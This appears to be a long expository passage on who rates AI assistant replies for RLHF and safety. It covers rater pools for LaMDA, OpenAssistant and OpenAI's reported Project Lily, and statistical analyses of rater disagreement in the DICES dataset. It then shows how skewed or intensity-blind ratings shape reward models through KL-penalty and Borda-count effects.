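LaMDA used two pools of people, and Thoppilan and colleagues published the make-up of both. The first pool, a mixture of Google employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers, held the conversations. A supplier of crowdworkers in the United States then recruited the second pool, 116 people who judged the replies. The team tried to recruit a representative group for each pool.

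| | Holding conversations (106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers) | Judging safety (116 crowdworkers) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 53% |
| Women | 37% | 46% |
| Aged 18–34 | 62% | 45% |
| Aged 55 or over | 4% | 15% |
| White | 62% | 41% |
| Black or African American | 13% | 27% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Not listed | 13% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 44% | 27% |
| High school or some college | 6% | 23% |

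The figures for the conversations are the less reliable of the two sets. The survey was optional, and 86% of the volunteers answered it. Several volunteers came to more than one session, and they are counted each time because Google had removed their identities. In both columns, a person who gave two ethnicities counts under each.

The mostly volunteer group was younger, whiter and much more educated than the group that a supplier had recruited for pay. This is only one comparison, and it can't isolate the effect of volunteering because the volunteers came largely from inside a technology company. But it fits the general pattern that open calls attract people who resemble those who issued them.

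The people who held the conversations also determined what the safety raters would judge. Google asked for some conversations on sensitive topics and let participants decide what counted as sensitive. In others, participants tried to provoke the model into breaking the safety rules. Thoppilan and colleagues report that most participants found the common problems but not the rarer ones. Hardly any participants were over 55, so they may not have thought to test, for instance, how the model answers someone who wants help sending money to a new friend online. A more varied group of safety raters could not have made up for this, because they saw only the conversations that others had started.

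The safety pool was diverse but didn't match the American population. Black and Native American raters were overrepresented, and people over 65, at 4% of the pool, were heavily underrepresented. This mix suits a search for insults and stereotypes, but it distorts estimates of what Americans on average consider safe. Because the distortion is known, developers can partly correct it by weighting the ratings.

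The pool was also small for the amount of work. Three people judged each of 48,348 replies, which comes to about 1,250 judgements per person. Each of InstructGPT's forty or so contractors made up about 2.5% of the pool, so replacing two people could have moved any percentage describing it by five points. Such percentages describe whoever had the job that year rather than a stable population of raters, and a new supplier or a second advert could change them completely.

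### OpenAssistant and its volunteers

The largest test of what happens when nobody gets paid is OpenAssistant, an open project to build something like ChatGPT. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, released what its volunteers had produced: 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 people took part. They wrote requests, wrote the assistant's replies to other people's requests, labelled messages for qualities such as politeness and violence, and ranked competing replies. (Software generated 8,576 of the messages.)

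Publicity determined who heard about the project. English and Spanish messages dominate the data. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English to the project's origins among English-speaking open-source machine learning enthusiasts, and the Spanish to promotion by prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning, including Carlos Santana. Many new contributors also joined when videos about the project appeared on YouTube. The mix of languages therefore reflects who watches videos about machine learning far more than how many people in the world speak each language or would use an assistant in it. The data covers 35 languages, but most of them are represented by only the few speakers who happened to join.

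Volunteers could also choose their tasks. So many chose to write opening requests that the organisers had to run a lottery to decide which requests would get replies. Of the 66,497 conversations in the data, 52,159 (78%) consist of only an opening request, and just 10,968 reached completion. Paid workers do dull tasks because somebody assigns them, but these organisers offered more points for harder tasks and otherwise depended on volunteers' curiosity.

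The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each, but a small number of them supplied a significant part of the data. Kilcher and colleagues think these people's values and interests are probably over-represented as a result. Recruiting thousands more casual volunteers would have done little to correct this, because each group's influence on training depends on how many ratings it supplies.

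The figures usually given for the volunteers, 89.1% men and a median age of 26, come from a survey that Kilcher and colleagues announced on the project's channel on Discord, a chat platform. The survey drew 270 answers, equal to about 2% of the number of volunteers. It included only people who had joined the Discord group, were active around the time of the announcement, and chose to fill in the form. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect that active contributors were more likely to respond, but their discussion of the project's limitations presents the figures as describing "the annotators".

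The 270 respondents were not a random sample. If they had been, the figure for men would typically be off by about two percentage points, but that estimate doesn't account for differences between them and the 98% of volunteers who didn't respond. Another answer in the same survey shows the problem more clearly. Over 95% of respondents said they were glad to have contributed, and only four people disagreed, but volunteers who found the work tedious and left after ten minutes were unlikely to be on Discord weeks later to say so. The figure on gender may suffer less from this than the one on satisfaction, because there is no obvious reason why so many women who contributed would avoid the channel that an even split would be hidden. It is a safe guess that most volunteers were young men, but the survey can't establish whether the share was 89% or 75%.

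The volunteers who contributed the most ratings were probably more likely to answer the survey, so it may describe the ratings better than it describes the volunteers as a whole. Checking this requires linking survey answers to the number of ratings each respondent gave.

Kilcher and colleagues ran a small test of political leanings and found that a model trained on the volunteers' data gave more balanced and varied answers than ChatGPT. They warn that the result is very preliminary, and political questionnaires are weak evidence about judgements of harm. Even so, the result illustrates that the make-up of a pool, such as its share of young men, shows where to look for bias but not which way the bias runs. To reduce bias, the researchers suggested starting some conversations from a random Wikipedia page, which would widen the topics but leave the same people judging the answers.

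### What points and moderators reward

OpenAssistant rewarded volunteers with status: they earned points for each task, rose through levels, and appeared on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. A large share of the points came later and depended on other volunteers. Someone who wrote a reply as the assistant gained more points if others ranked it highly, and lost points if they labelled it spam or voted it down.

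The leaderboards favor people with time to spare, such as a student with free evenings, over someone with two jobs and children. People who enjoy that kind of competition may also differ from those who don't in other ways. The leaderboards therefore add to the imbalance between heavy and casual contributors, but they are also how a project with no money got over 600,000 tasks done.

The deferred points reward agreement with the existing volunteers. If most of the early volunteers like a certain kind of reply, say a brisk and technical one, newcomers who write differently don't collect these points and have less reason to stay. Over time, the pool could grow more alike even if people of every kind kept signing up. This is only a suspicion, because Kilcher and colleagues did not test for it and the rule applied more to writing replies than to ranking them.

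Moderation had a similar effect. The system automatically removed messages that several users had flagged as spam, and volunteer moderators could delete any message, or everything a user had written, at their own discretion. To help them find troublemakers, a "Trollboard" ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. An open internet project needs something like this, but users down-vote unpopular messages as well as vandalism, and the moderators had to tell the two apart.

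The project had deleted just under 5% of a sample of about 74,800 messages from finished conversations. An automatic detector scored the deleted messages as more toxic on average than the rest, but both groups scored low, so most deletions must have had other reasons. Kilcher and colleagues mention factual errors and bad grammar, and a message also disappeared if it answered one that moderators had removed. Deleting messages for bad grammar improves an assistant's prose, but it most affects people writing in their second language.

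ChatGPT was already popular while OpenAssistant was collecting data, and some volunteers pasted in its answers as their own. Points may have encouraged this, though the guidelines forbade it. The organisers banned people they caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but they concede that they can't have found every case. The pasted answers they missed reflected the preferences of OpenAI's forty-odd contractors and their successors.

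The guidelines told volunteers not to write requests that the assistant could only refuse. This was a sensible way for a project built on goodwill to keep out unpleasant material, but it gave volunteers few chances to show what a good refusal looks like. A perfectly representative set of volunteers would have left the same gap, because they would have followed the same guideline. Kilcher and colleagues recommend their models for academic research only.

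### Project Lily

OpenAI now recruits raters on a larger scale than it did for InstructGPT. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media in September, that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and to rate and criticize the replies. His sources were leaked internal documents and people who do the work. The documents describe training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models.

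According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor summarizes what the user was trying to do and then scores several versions of the reply from one to seven. The contractor also sees a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user. This context helps the contractor guess a stranger's preferences. For example, a user who asks for an angry message after months of describing a partner's threats needs a different reply from one who has just lost an argument.

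The requests come from a far wider range of people than any group of volunteers could include, because ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. They are still a selective sample, because OpenAI turns on the setting that allows this use by default for consumer plans but not for business and educational customers, as Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* explains. People who have turned the setting off are also missing, and they may well have the most sensitive things to discuss. Anthropic reviews conversations only from users who have its equivalent setting on, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

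In Project Lily, contractors rate conversations they were not part of, whereas users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate answers given to them. Using contractors has one clear advantage for reducing sycophancy, because a person who has just been flattered is in a poor position to mark the flattery down.

Pay at Project Lily is reportedly over $50 an hour. The Insider notes that this is well above the average for similar moderation work in the technology industry, but that the figure comes from one reviewer in North America. It may not apply to contractors elsewhere. If such pay is widespread, the work will attract people whom ordinary crowdwork never reaches, such as professionals between jobs. DeepMind's policy for Sparrow was to pay at least the living wage wherever a rater lived, which would draw a different group. Higher pay probably brings in more careful raters, but it does not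 make them more like the users. Recruitment runs through Mercor and a recruiting firm, Crossing Hurdles, so firms with no stake in how ChatGPT behaves partly control the stages at which people drop out.

According to Tom's Hardware, the reviewer also complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. One person's account can't show how common the problem is. Where it occurs, two contractors may give different scores because they read the guidelines in different weeks, and a developer who sees only the scores could mistake this for a difference in values. Replacing the contractors with a random sample of users would not remove the contradictions.

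Most of this work is what Coyne calls extension, because OpenAI has decided that it wants fewer emojis, less flattery and no claims of personal experience, and contractors apply that decision to cases. The contractors' backgrounds matter more when they judge whether a response is "patronizing", one of the faults they look for. People of different ages and countries find different sentences patronizing, and the guidelines would have to be very detailed to remove the difference. Project Lily doesn't assess factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, and a separate process checks for users who may intend to hurt someone. Knowing who Project Lily's contractors are therefore doesn't show who judges harm at OpenAI.

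### What outsiders can't see

Public knowledge of this pool comes from a leak. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI did not answer directly when 404 Media asked whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their conversations, and that after publication the company pointed to a page saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Users can learn from this that raters exist, but not how many there are, which countries they live in, or which languages they read.

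Meta's public comments have the same limits. The company told Fortune (2025) that it works with contractors to improve the quality of its training data and restricts what personal information they see. That restriction matters to users, but Meta did not describe the contractors themselves in the statement.

Companies have some reasons not to describe their raters in detail. A detailed table could compromise raters' privacy by identifying people in a pool of forty, and suppliers may replace raters so often that any description soon goes out of date. Neither reason applies to totals for a pool of several hundred. An outsider trying to work out which way such a pool might lean would need the number of raters for each language, their broad demographics and how many declined to give them, the test that applicants had to pass, and the share of ratings that came from the busiest tenth of raters.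 Google's 2022 appendix on LaMDA covered a good part of this in two tables and a few paragraphs. PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries, went further and recorded who gave each rating.

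## Collecting safety ratings and reading disagreement

An unrepresentative pool of raters can distort safety ratings, depending on how differently groups judge safety. Measuring those differences requires far more ratings per conversation than training does. Developers usually have three to five people rate each conversation, which is too few to show how each of several groups would answer.

### The DICES conversations

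Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, in *DICES Dataset*, released a collection large enough for the purpose in 2023. They drew 1,340 conversations from the roughly 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters read each conversation and judged the chatbot's last reply. The collection has two parts:

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
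| Raters | 173, in India and the United States | 123, in the United States |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after removals |
| Who rated what | Each rater saw a subset | Every rater saw every conversation |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Main comparison | Countries | Ethnicity, age and gender |

The safety questions cover five kinds of problem: content that could lead directly to serious harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political partisanship, and breaches of company policy such as endorsing a brand. Raters answered yes, no or unsure to each question. A single yes made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". In DICES-350, just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

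Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter. They judged 30% of all the conversations unsafe when the majority said safe, and 4% safe when the majority said unsafe. Part of the gap comes from using a majority vote, since a conversation that 45% of raters flag still counts as safe. Whether the gap counts as a failure by the raters depends on which of Coyne's roles they were meant to fill.

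One conversation shows how much the mix of raters can matter. A user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. The share who called it unsafe was 70% among Black raters and 36% among White raters. A majority of five raters drawn at random from the Black group would call it unsafe about 84% of the time, compared with about 25% for five drawn from the White group.

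These percentages describe 23 Black and 25 White raters. If each group were a random sample, the 34-point gap would have a 95% interval from about 7 to 61 points. The researchers picked this conversation because it illustrates a difference, so it can't show how large the difference usually is.

### What a multilevel model estimates

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for the usual differences across both parts of DICES together, using 101,286 overall verdicts from 252 raters on all 1,340 conversations. A shorter version appeared as *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (2024).

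Comparing the share of women's verdicts that are "unsafe" with the share of men's can mislead in two ways. First, a single rater supplied up to 350 verdicts in DICES-350, so a few very strict women could make women as a group look strict, and the large number of verdicts would make the result look certain. Second, outside DICES-350, raters saw different conversations, so one group may have judged nastier ones.

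A multilevel model deals with both problems by estimating several things at once. It supposes that each rater forms an impression of how unsafe a reply is, and that this impression is a sum:

impression = conversation + group + individual + remainder

The first term is how unsafe the conversation seems to raters in general. The second is the average difference associated with the rater's ethnicity, gender, age and education. The third is how much stricter or more lenient this person is than others with the same traits, and the remainder is the variation these three terms don't explain. If the impression passes one threshold, the rater answers "unsure", and if it passes a higher one, "unsafe". The model is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold.

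The preprint's estimates for a model without demographic information imply that about 32% of the variation in impressions comes from differences between conversations, 28% from differences between raters, and 40% from the remainder. The remainder includes both careless clicks and real reactions of one person to one conversation, such as a generally lenient rater's reaction to a slur that has been used against them. Homan and colleagues mostly had only one verdict from each rater on each conversation, so the model cannot separate the two.

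### Groups and individuals

The preprint labels its estimates "odds ratios", but its model is of a different type (a probit model), and the figures appear to be the model's coefficients in exponential form. Phrases in both versions such as "3.12 times more likely" should therefore not be taken literally. Percentages are easier to interpret. Take a conversation that a typical rater in the comparison group has a 30% chance of calling unsafe. For otherwise similar raters in other groups, Homan and colleagues' simplest demographic model implies the following chances:

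| Comparison | Typical rater's chance of "unsafe" (95% interval) | Chance that a random member of the first group is stricter than one of the second |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian and White | 73% (60–83%) | 81% |
| Indigenous and White | 62% (38–82%) | 74% |
| Latine and White | 39% (26–54%) | 58% |
| Black and White | 35% (22–50%) | 54% |
| East Asian and White | 12% (6–21%) | 31% |
| Women and men | 38% (29–48%) | 57% |
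| Generation X or older and Generation Z | 14% (11–17%) | 33% |

Some groups clearly judge safety differently on average. The largest difference, between South Asian and White raters, is mostly a difference between countries, because nearly all the South Asian raters lived in India. The estimate for Indigenous raters comes from ten people. For Black and Latine raters and for women, the intervals include 30%, so the data are compatible with no average difference from the comparison group.

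As the last column shows, most of these labels are little help in predicting how strict one rater will be, because strictness varies widely within every group. If the typical rater in a group has a 30% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, about two-thirds of that group have a chance between 8% and 65%. If a developer picks one woman and one man at random, the man is stricter 43% of the time. Even for the lynching conversation, guessing each Black or White rater's verdict from the majority in their group would be right for only 32 of 48 people, compared with 25 for guessing "unsafe" for everybody.

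An average difference between groups of raters also may not hold for a particular conversation. Older raters flagged fewer conversations overall, but 67% of those in Generation X or older called the lynching reply unsafe, compared with 55% of Generation Z.

A second model let the effect of one trait depend on another, which researchers call intersectionality. Women were slightly stricter than men among White raters. The gap was wider among South Asian raters and reversed among East Asian raters. On the model's scale, where unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 1, the gap between women and men was 0.78 lower for East Asian than for White raters (95% interval 0.13 to 1.46 lower), and 0.50 higher for South Asian raters (0.07 lower to 1.08 higher). Homan and colleagues acknowledge that this model predicts ratings about as well as the simpler one. They also conclude that ethnicity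 matters only in combination with other traits, but their simpler model contradicts this. The second model's coefficient for "South Asian" describes only men in the first round of collection, so a small value does not rule out an average difference for South Asian raters overall.

Ratings also depended on how harmful the conversation was. Experts had sorted about half of the conversations into benign, debatable, moderate and extreme. White women of average age and education were 11 percentage points more likely to rate an extreme conversation "unsafe" than a benign one, and Indigenous women were 33 points more likely (53% versus 20%). Under the model, there is a 99% chance that Indigenous raters respond more strongly to severity than White raters do, but only a 23% chance that the difference is large by the researchers' definition.

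The preprint also suggests that raters of colour are more sensitive to harmful content in general, because they flagged more in the third round of collection, which produced DICES-350. This inference is weak. The preprint assumes that the third round had the more harmful conversations, but the published version reports that its conversations were less harmful on average. The most striking figure, for South Asian raters, is based on at most five people, because the third round took place only in the United States.

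### Ratings without an opinion behind them

All of this assumes that a rating expresses a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute that in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that researchers should check whether ratings are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart often give nearly unrelated answers, and that many will offer an opinion on something they have never considered.

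Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four things a rating can be. It may be a non-attitude, an answer given only because the task requires one. It may be a preference the rater constructs on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It may be an artifact of misreading the task. Or it may be a genuine preference, which should stay much the same when the rater sees the question again later or in different words.

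Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in PRISM and found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same model's identical answers to the same request at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences, though they accept that this sorting, unlike the scores, is interpretation. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, the 44 show that such inconsistencies happen but not how often.

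Their main figure for PRISM, that the typical rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar requests, is less informative than it sounds. Of the 136 conflicting pairs they examined further, only 65 had both the same request and the same answer. When the answers differ, raters who score them differently are doing what the researchers asked.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests are, from 0 to 100. In each of three pairs, the two requests asked for the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one rater gave 100 to one and 0 to the other. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably disagree, but a 100-point gap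 is hard to explain if the rater read both requests carefully.

PluriHarms also shows a limit of numerical severity scales. Two questions about a school's student records, one more intrusive, received average scores of 28 and 51. Two requests for stories about children tormenting a cat, one much more graphic, received 68 and 74. Raters may have thought the two stories were about equally bad, or they may have had little room left on the scale after giving the milder one a high score. A single number also doesn't show whether two raters disagree about the request or only about what "70" means.

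Carelessness and constructed answers probably don't explain the differences between groups. Random answers usually shrink such differences. If a fifth of each group answers at random, the gap between the groups shrinks by a fifth. Noise could create a gap if one group were much less careful than another, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. Groups may still consistently understand the question differently. Homan and colleagues note that South Asian women may have lacked cultural context for some of the conversations on which they differed most from other raters. A rater in Hyderabad who doesn't recognize an American euphemism may honestly answer "safe", and repeating the question wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding because the rater would give the same answer.

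Oesterling and colleagues infer each rater's safety policy from that rater's labels, which gives another way to interpret disagreement. If a formula fitted to someone's past ratings also predicts their new ones, that person is applying some rule, whether or not anyone else shares it. Poor prediction is harder to interpret because the rater may be careless or may be responding to something missing from the researchers' list of 483 features.

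### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent half of raters in PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters from the whole pool and from the more consistent half, counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50, and compared the results. The less consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing these raters therefore makes the remaining pool systematically stricter, which should not happen if their inconsistency is pure noise.

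The 18.6% figure may combine two results. The paper's appendix reports 17 flipped requests when the researchers kept only the consistent half of the raters and 11 when they kept only the inconsistent half. If the figure is their sum, filtering out inconsistent raters flips about 11% of requests. Splitting the pool into two random halves would also flip some close cases, but the analysis doesn't give that number for comparison.

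A larger problem is how this part of the paper measures inconsistency. The researchers sorted requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, relative to how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. They did not use repeated requests for this measure. If one rater gives every request about self-harm a score near 90, and another gives 10 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a request for methods, the second counts as less consistent, even though that rater draws the distinction an assistant needs to learn. The finding that inconsistent raters are more lenient may partly mean that people who draw such distinctions find fewer requests harmful. The simulation shows that the choice of whom to remove changes the labels, but it doesn't establish that the new labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open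 whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Shared working conditions

Averaging over many raters removes errors only if the errors are independent. Raters who work in the same week share guidelines, pay, deadlines and often the same run of unpleasant material. If a batch of graphic threats makes everyone briefly less sensitive to insults, all of that week's ratings shift in the same direction. This shift could be called rater state bias, because it comes from a change in the condition of the same raters.

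Suppose that each rating has variance s² and that any two ratings from the same week have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n ratings is then

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. If ρ is 0.05, 100 ratings carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and no number of ratings from that week carries more than 20 would. The value 0.05 is assumed here to show the arithmetic. A real project would have to measure ρ by having comparable raters judge the same replies in different weeks.

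DICES gives a rough measure of such a shift, because two rounds of raters judged the same 990 conversations. In Homan and colleagues' simplest demographic model, a conversation with a 30% chance of being rated "unsafe" in the first round had a 25% chance in the second (95% interval 22% to 28%). Only 13 raters worked in both rounds, so the shift may reflect the new raters, a change in conditions, or both.

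Making the rater pool representative does not stop fatigue from affecting ratings. Developers can limit the damage by spreading each reply's ratings over several days and teams, and by recording when each rating arrived and which version of the guidelines applied.

### Checks to build into the collection

Repeating items is the cheapest way to check whether raters are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, an estimate that a rater is 80% consistent is typically off by about nine percentage points. That is accurate enough to find raters who answer at random, but too rough to rank the others.

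Having several people rate each item reveals disagreement. If 30% of the pool would call a reply unsafe, three raters will all agree 37% of the time, five raters 17%, and ten raters 3%. Homan and colleagues recommend that projects short of money have each person rate fewer items so that more people can rate each one. This may also reduce raters' fatigue and exposure to abuse.

Developers also need to record raters' traits to find out which groups disagree. DICES collected them through an optional form after the work was finished, and every question had a "prefer not to answer" option. In the combined analysis, 44 of the 252 raters had no recorded ethnicity. Because people vary so much within groups, the traits are useful for checking averages but a poor basis for guessing what any one rater thinks.

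Asking raters about each harm separately shows what they disagree about. Two raters may both call a reply unsafe, one because it insults a religion and the other because it makes a false medical claim, and a single label would record this as agreement. The dataset should keep the separate answers even if training needs one label, because combining them can magnify mistakes. Under DICES's rule, one yes makes a reply unsafe. If a rater answers 16 questions and has an independent 2% chance of wrongly answering yes to each, the rater will label 28% of harmless replies unsafe.

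### Filtering for agreement

Filtering raters by how often they agree with others, like screening applicants for agreement, can remove people who recognize a harm that the majority misses. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters from the DICES analysis. They flagged people who gave the same answer repeatedly, worked unusually fast or slowly, or disagreed with others unusually often, then inspected each flagged rater's ratings by hand before removing anyone.

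Removing poor raters can also change a pool's make-up. Aroyo and colleagues' counts for DICES-350 before and after the removals show that 14 of 61 men were removed, but only 5 of 62 women and none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may have rushed more, but a developer who balances a pool and then filters it should still check the balance again.

Homan and colleagues mention "dog-whistling", racist language coded to look innocent, as a harm that may be visible only to raters who know the code. Suppose ten of 100 raters know it, and a fifth of the replies contain a coded insult. The ten flag all of these insults, while the other 90 raters flag them only by mistake, one time in ten. On the remaining replies, everyone agrees with the majority 90% of the time. The ten then agree with the majority on about 72% of all replies and the others on 90%, so removing raters who agree less than 75% of the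 time removes only the ten. The share of "unsafe" ratings on the coded insults falls from 19% to 10%, and all the remaining ones are mistakes. Repeated items would have shown that the ten were rating consistently, because they would flag the same insults again.

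## Turning ratings into a reward

After filtering, developers train the reward model on the remaining ratings, so any bias left in them passes into the model's scores and then into the assistant's behaviour.

### From the pool to the assistant

Suppose half of the target population is younger and half is older. Younger people prefer A, the angry message, 60% of the time, and older people prefer it 20% of the time. Recruitment has drifted toward younger people, who now provide 90% of the ratings.

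The reward model is trained without raters' ages. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that such a model fits the data best when it predicts the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. In this pool, the average preference for A is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%, or 56%, compared with 40% in the population. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the pool's ratings produce a reward gap, r(A) − r(B), of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. The population's ratings would have produced a gap of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41.

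The effect on the assistant depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. Let p be the share of ratings that favour A, and suppose that the starting model is equally likely to give A or B. The best policy then gives A with probability

p^(1/β) / (p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β))

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the general form of this result and concludes that RLHF "vastly overrepresents the majority preference". In the example, it gives these figures:

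| | Ratings from the pool | Ratings from the population |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A | 56% | 40% |
| Reward gap, r(A) − r(B) | 0.24 | −0.41 |
| How often the policy gives A, β = 1 | 56% | 40% |
| How often the policy gives A, β = 0.5 | 62% | 31% |
| How often the policy gives A, β = 0.1 | 92% | 2% |

As before, more ratings from the same pool would not reduce the bias. With 10,000 ratings, the standard error of the 56% figure is about half a percentage point, but the bias is still 16 points.

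With a weak penalty, a moderate skew in the pool does little harm, but the harm grows quickly near a threshold. The ratings favour B as long as younger people supply less than 75% of them. When younger people supply 60%, the assistant gives A only 8% of the time. As their share rises from 70% to 80%, the assistant goes from giving A 31% of the time to 69%. A developer can't judge the harm from the size of the skew alone, because the harm also depends on how close the population is to an even split.

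Tilts as small as 56% occur in real data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer was preferred 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets. Reward models fitted to such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. This amplification happened before any reinforcement learning, so it adds to the effect of β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who favour answers that agree with the user. If a single score can reproduce the population's preferences exactly, the direction of the raters' average tilt determines whether the reward favours agreement.

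Rater state bias can also produce a tilt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a lasting shift of this kind survives averaging even when raters' errors are independent. They propose a way to test this but have no data yet.

### Votes without intensity

Now suppose the pool matches the population exactly. Compared with B, answer A makes 60% of people better off by 1 unit, because they enjoy venting. It makes the other 40% worse off by 10 units, because the message provokes somebody dangerous. If everyone votes for the answer that is better for them, A wins 60 to 40, and with β at 0.1 the assistant gives A 98% of the time. But the average effect of giving A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10, or −3.4 units.

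A better analysis of the same votes could not reveal the problem. If 60% of people gained 10 units from A and 40% lost 1, the votes would be identical, but the average effect would be +5.6. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result for votes that depend on which answer a rater values more but not on how much more. For any method that turns such votes into scores, the scores will rank the answers differently from their average benefit in some population, even with unlimited votes.

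The paper's example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of the company's customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students. RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grants less often, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. One problem is that the customers are richer than students in general, which better sampling could fix. But even with a perfect sample, if most students had no use for the grants, RLHF would still train the assistant to mention them less often.

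Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the scores rank answers by average benefit, even when people disagree, if individual reactions vary around the average independently, in the same way for every answer, and with no unusual shape to the variation. These conditions may roughly hold for two polite replies that differ in style, but they describe harm poorly, because a dangerous answer may matter enormously to a few people while a safe one matters a little to everybody.

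Averaging benefits assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and it lets a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be "quite dangerous" too.

Inconsistency among raters makes the problem smaller. People with little at stake tend to choose inconsistently between two answers, while people with a lot at stake rarely do. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own gain or loss as the gap in scores. Those who gain 1 unit from A choose it 73% of the time, and those who lose 10 almost never do. A then gets only 44% of the votes and loses. In this example, B wins whenever the people with the small stake choose A less than five times in six. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore discard the only evidence that they hardly care.

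### Three answers and the Borda count

Most requests have more than two possible answers, and the ratings of those answers can depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that data are unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

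Suppose there is a third answer, C, which is a flat refusal. Of the raters, 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. Averaged across its two pairings, A wins 60% of comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so the reward model ranks B first. The best fit puts B about 0.3 points above A, and with β at 0.1 the assistant gives B about 95% of the time. If raters had never seen C, the assistant would have given A 98% of the time.

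The Borda count can pass over an answer that beats every other answer head-to-head, as A does here, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this as a failure. Choosing B is still easy to defend, since everybody ranks it first or second. The influence of C is harder to defend, because nobody ranks C first, yet the developer's decision to include it changes what the assistant does.

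*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that RLHF does pick the head-to-head winner if only one person rates each comparison. This is compatible with the previous claim, though it seems to contradict it. With one vote per pair, an answer that beats every other has won all its comparisons, so no answer can outrank it. But it won only the votes of those particular raters, and different raters might have produced another winner.

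The Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If A's supporters all claim to prefer the flat refusal to the calmer draft, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but volunteers who care about a topic might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and adopts that person's choice. Participants then do best by voting honestly, but a harmful answer wins whenever the person picked wants it.

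### How much a single score can cost

Chakraborty and colleagues put a lower limit on how badly a single reward fits a particular group. The limit is proportional to

ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the ratings and ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the other groups. In the example with two age groups, the pooled figure of 56% for A is 36 points away from older people's 20%. That distance is 0.9 times the 40-point difference between the groups. A balanced pool would reduce it to 20 points, but only a pool made up entirely of older people would reduce it to zero.

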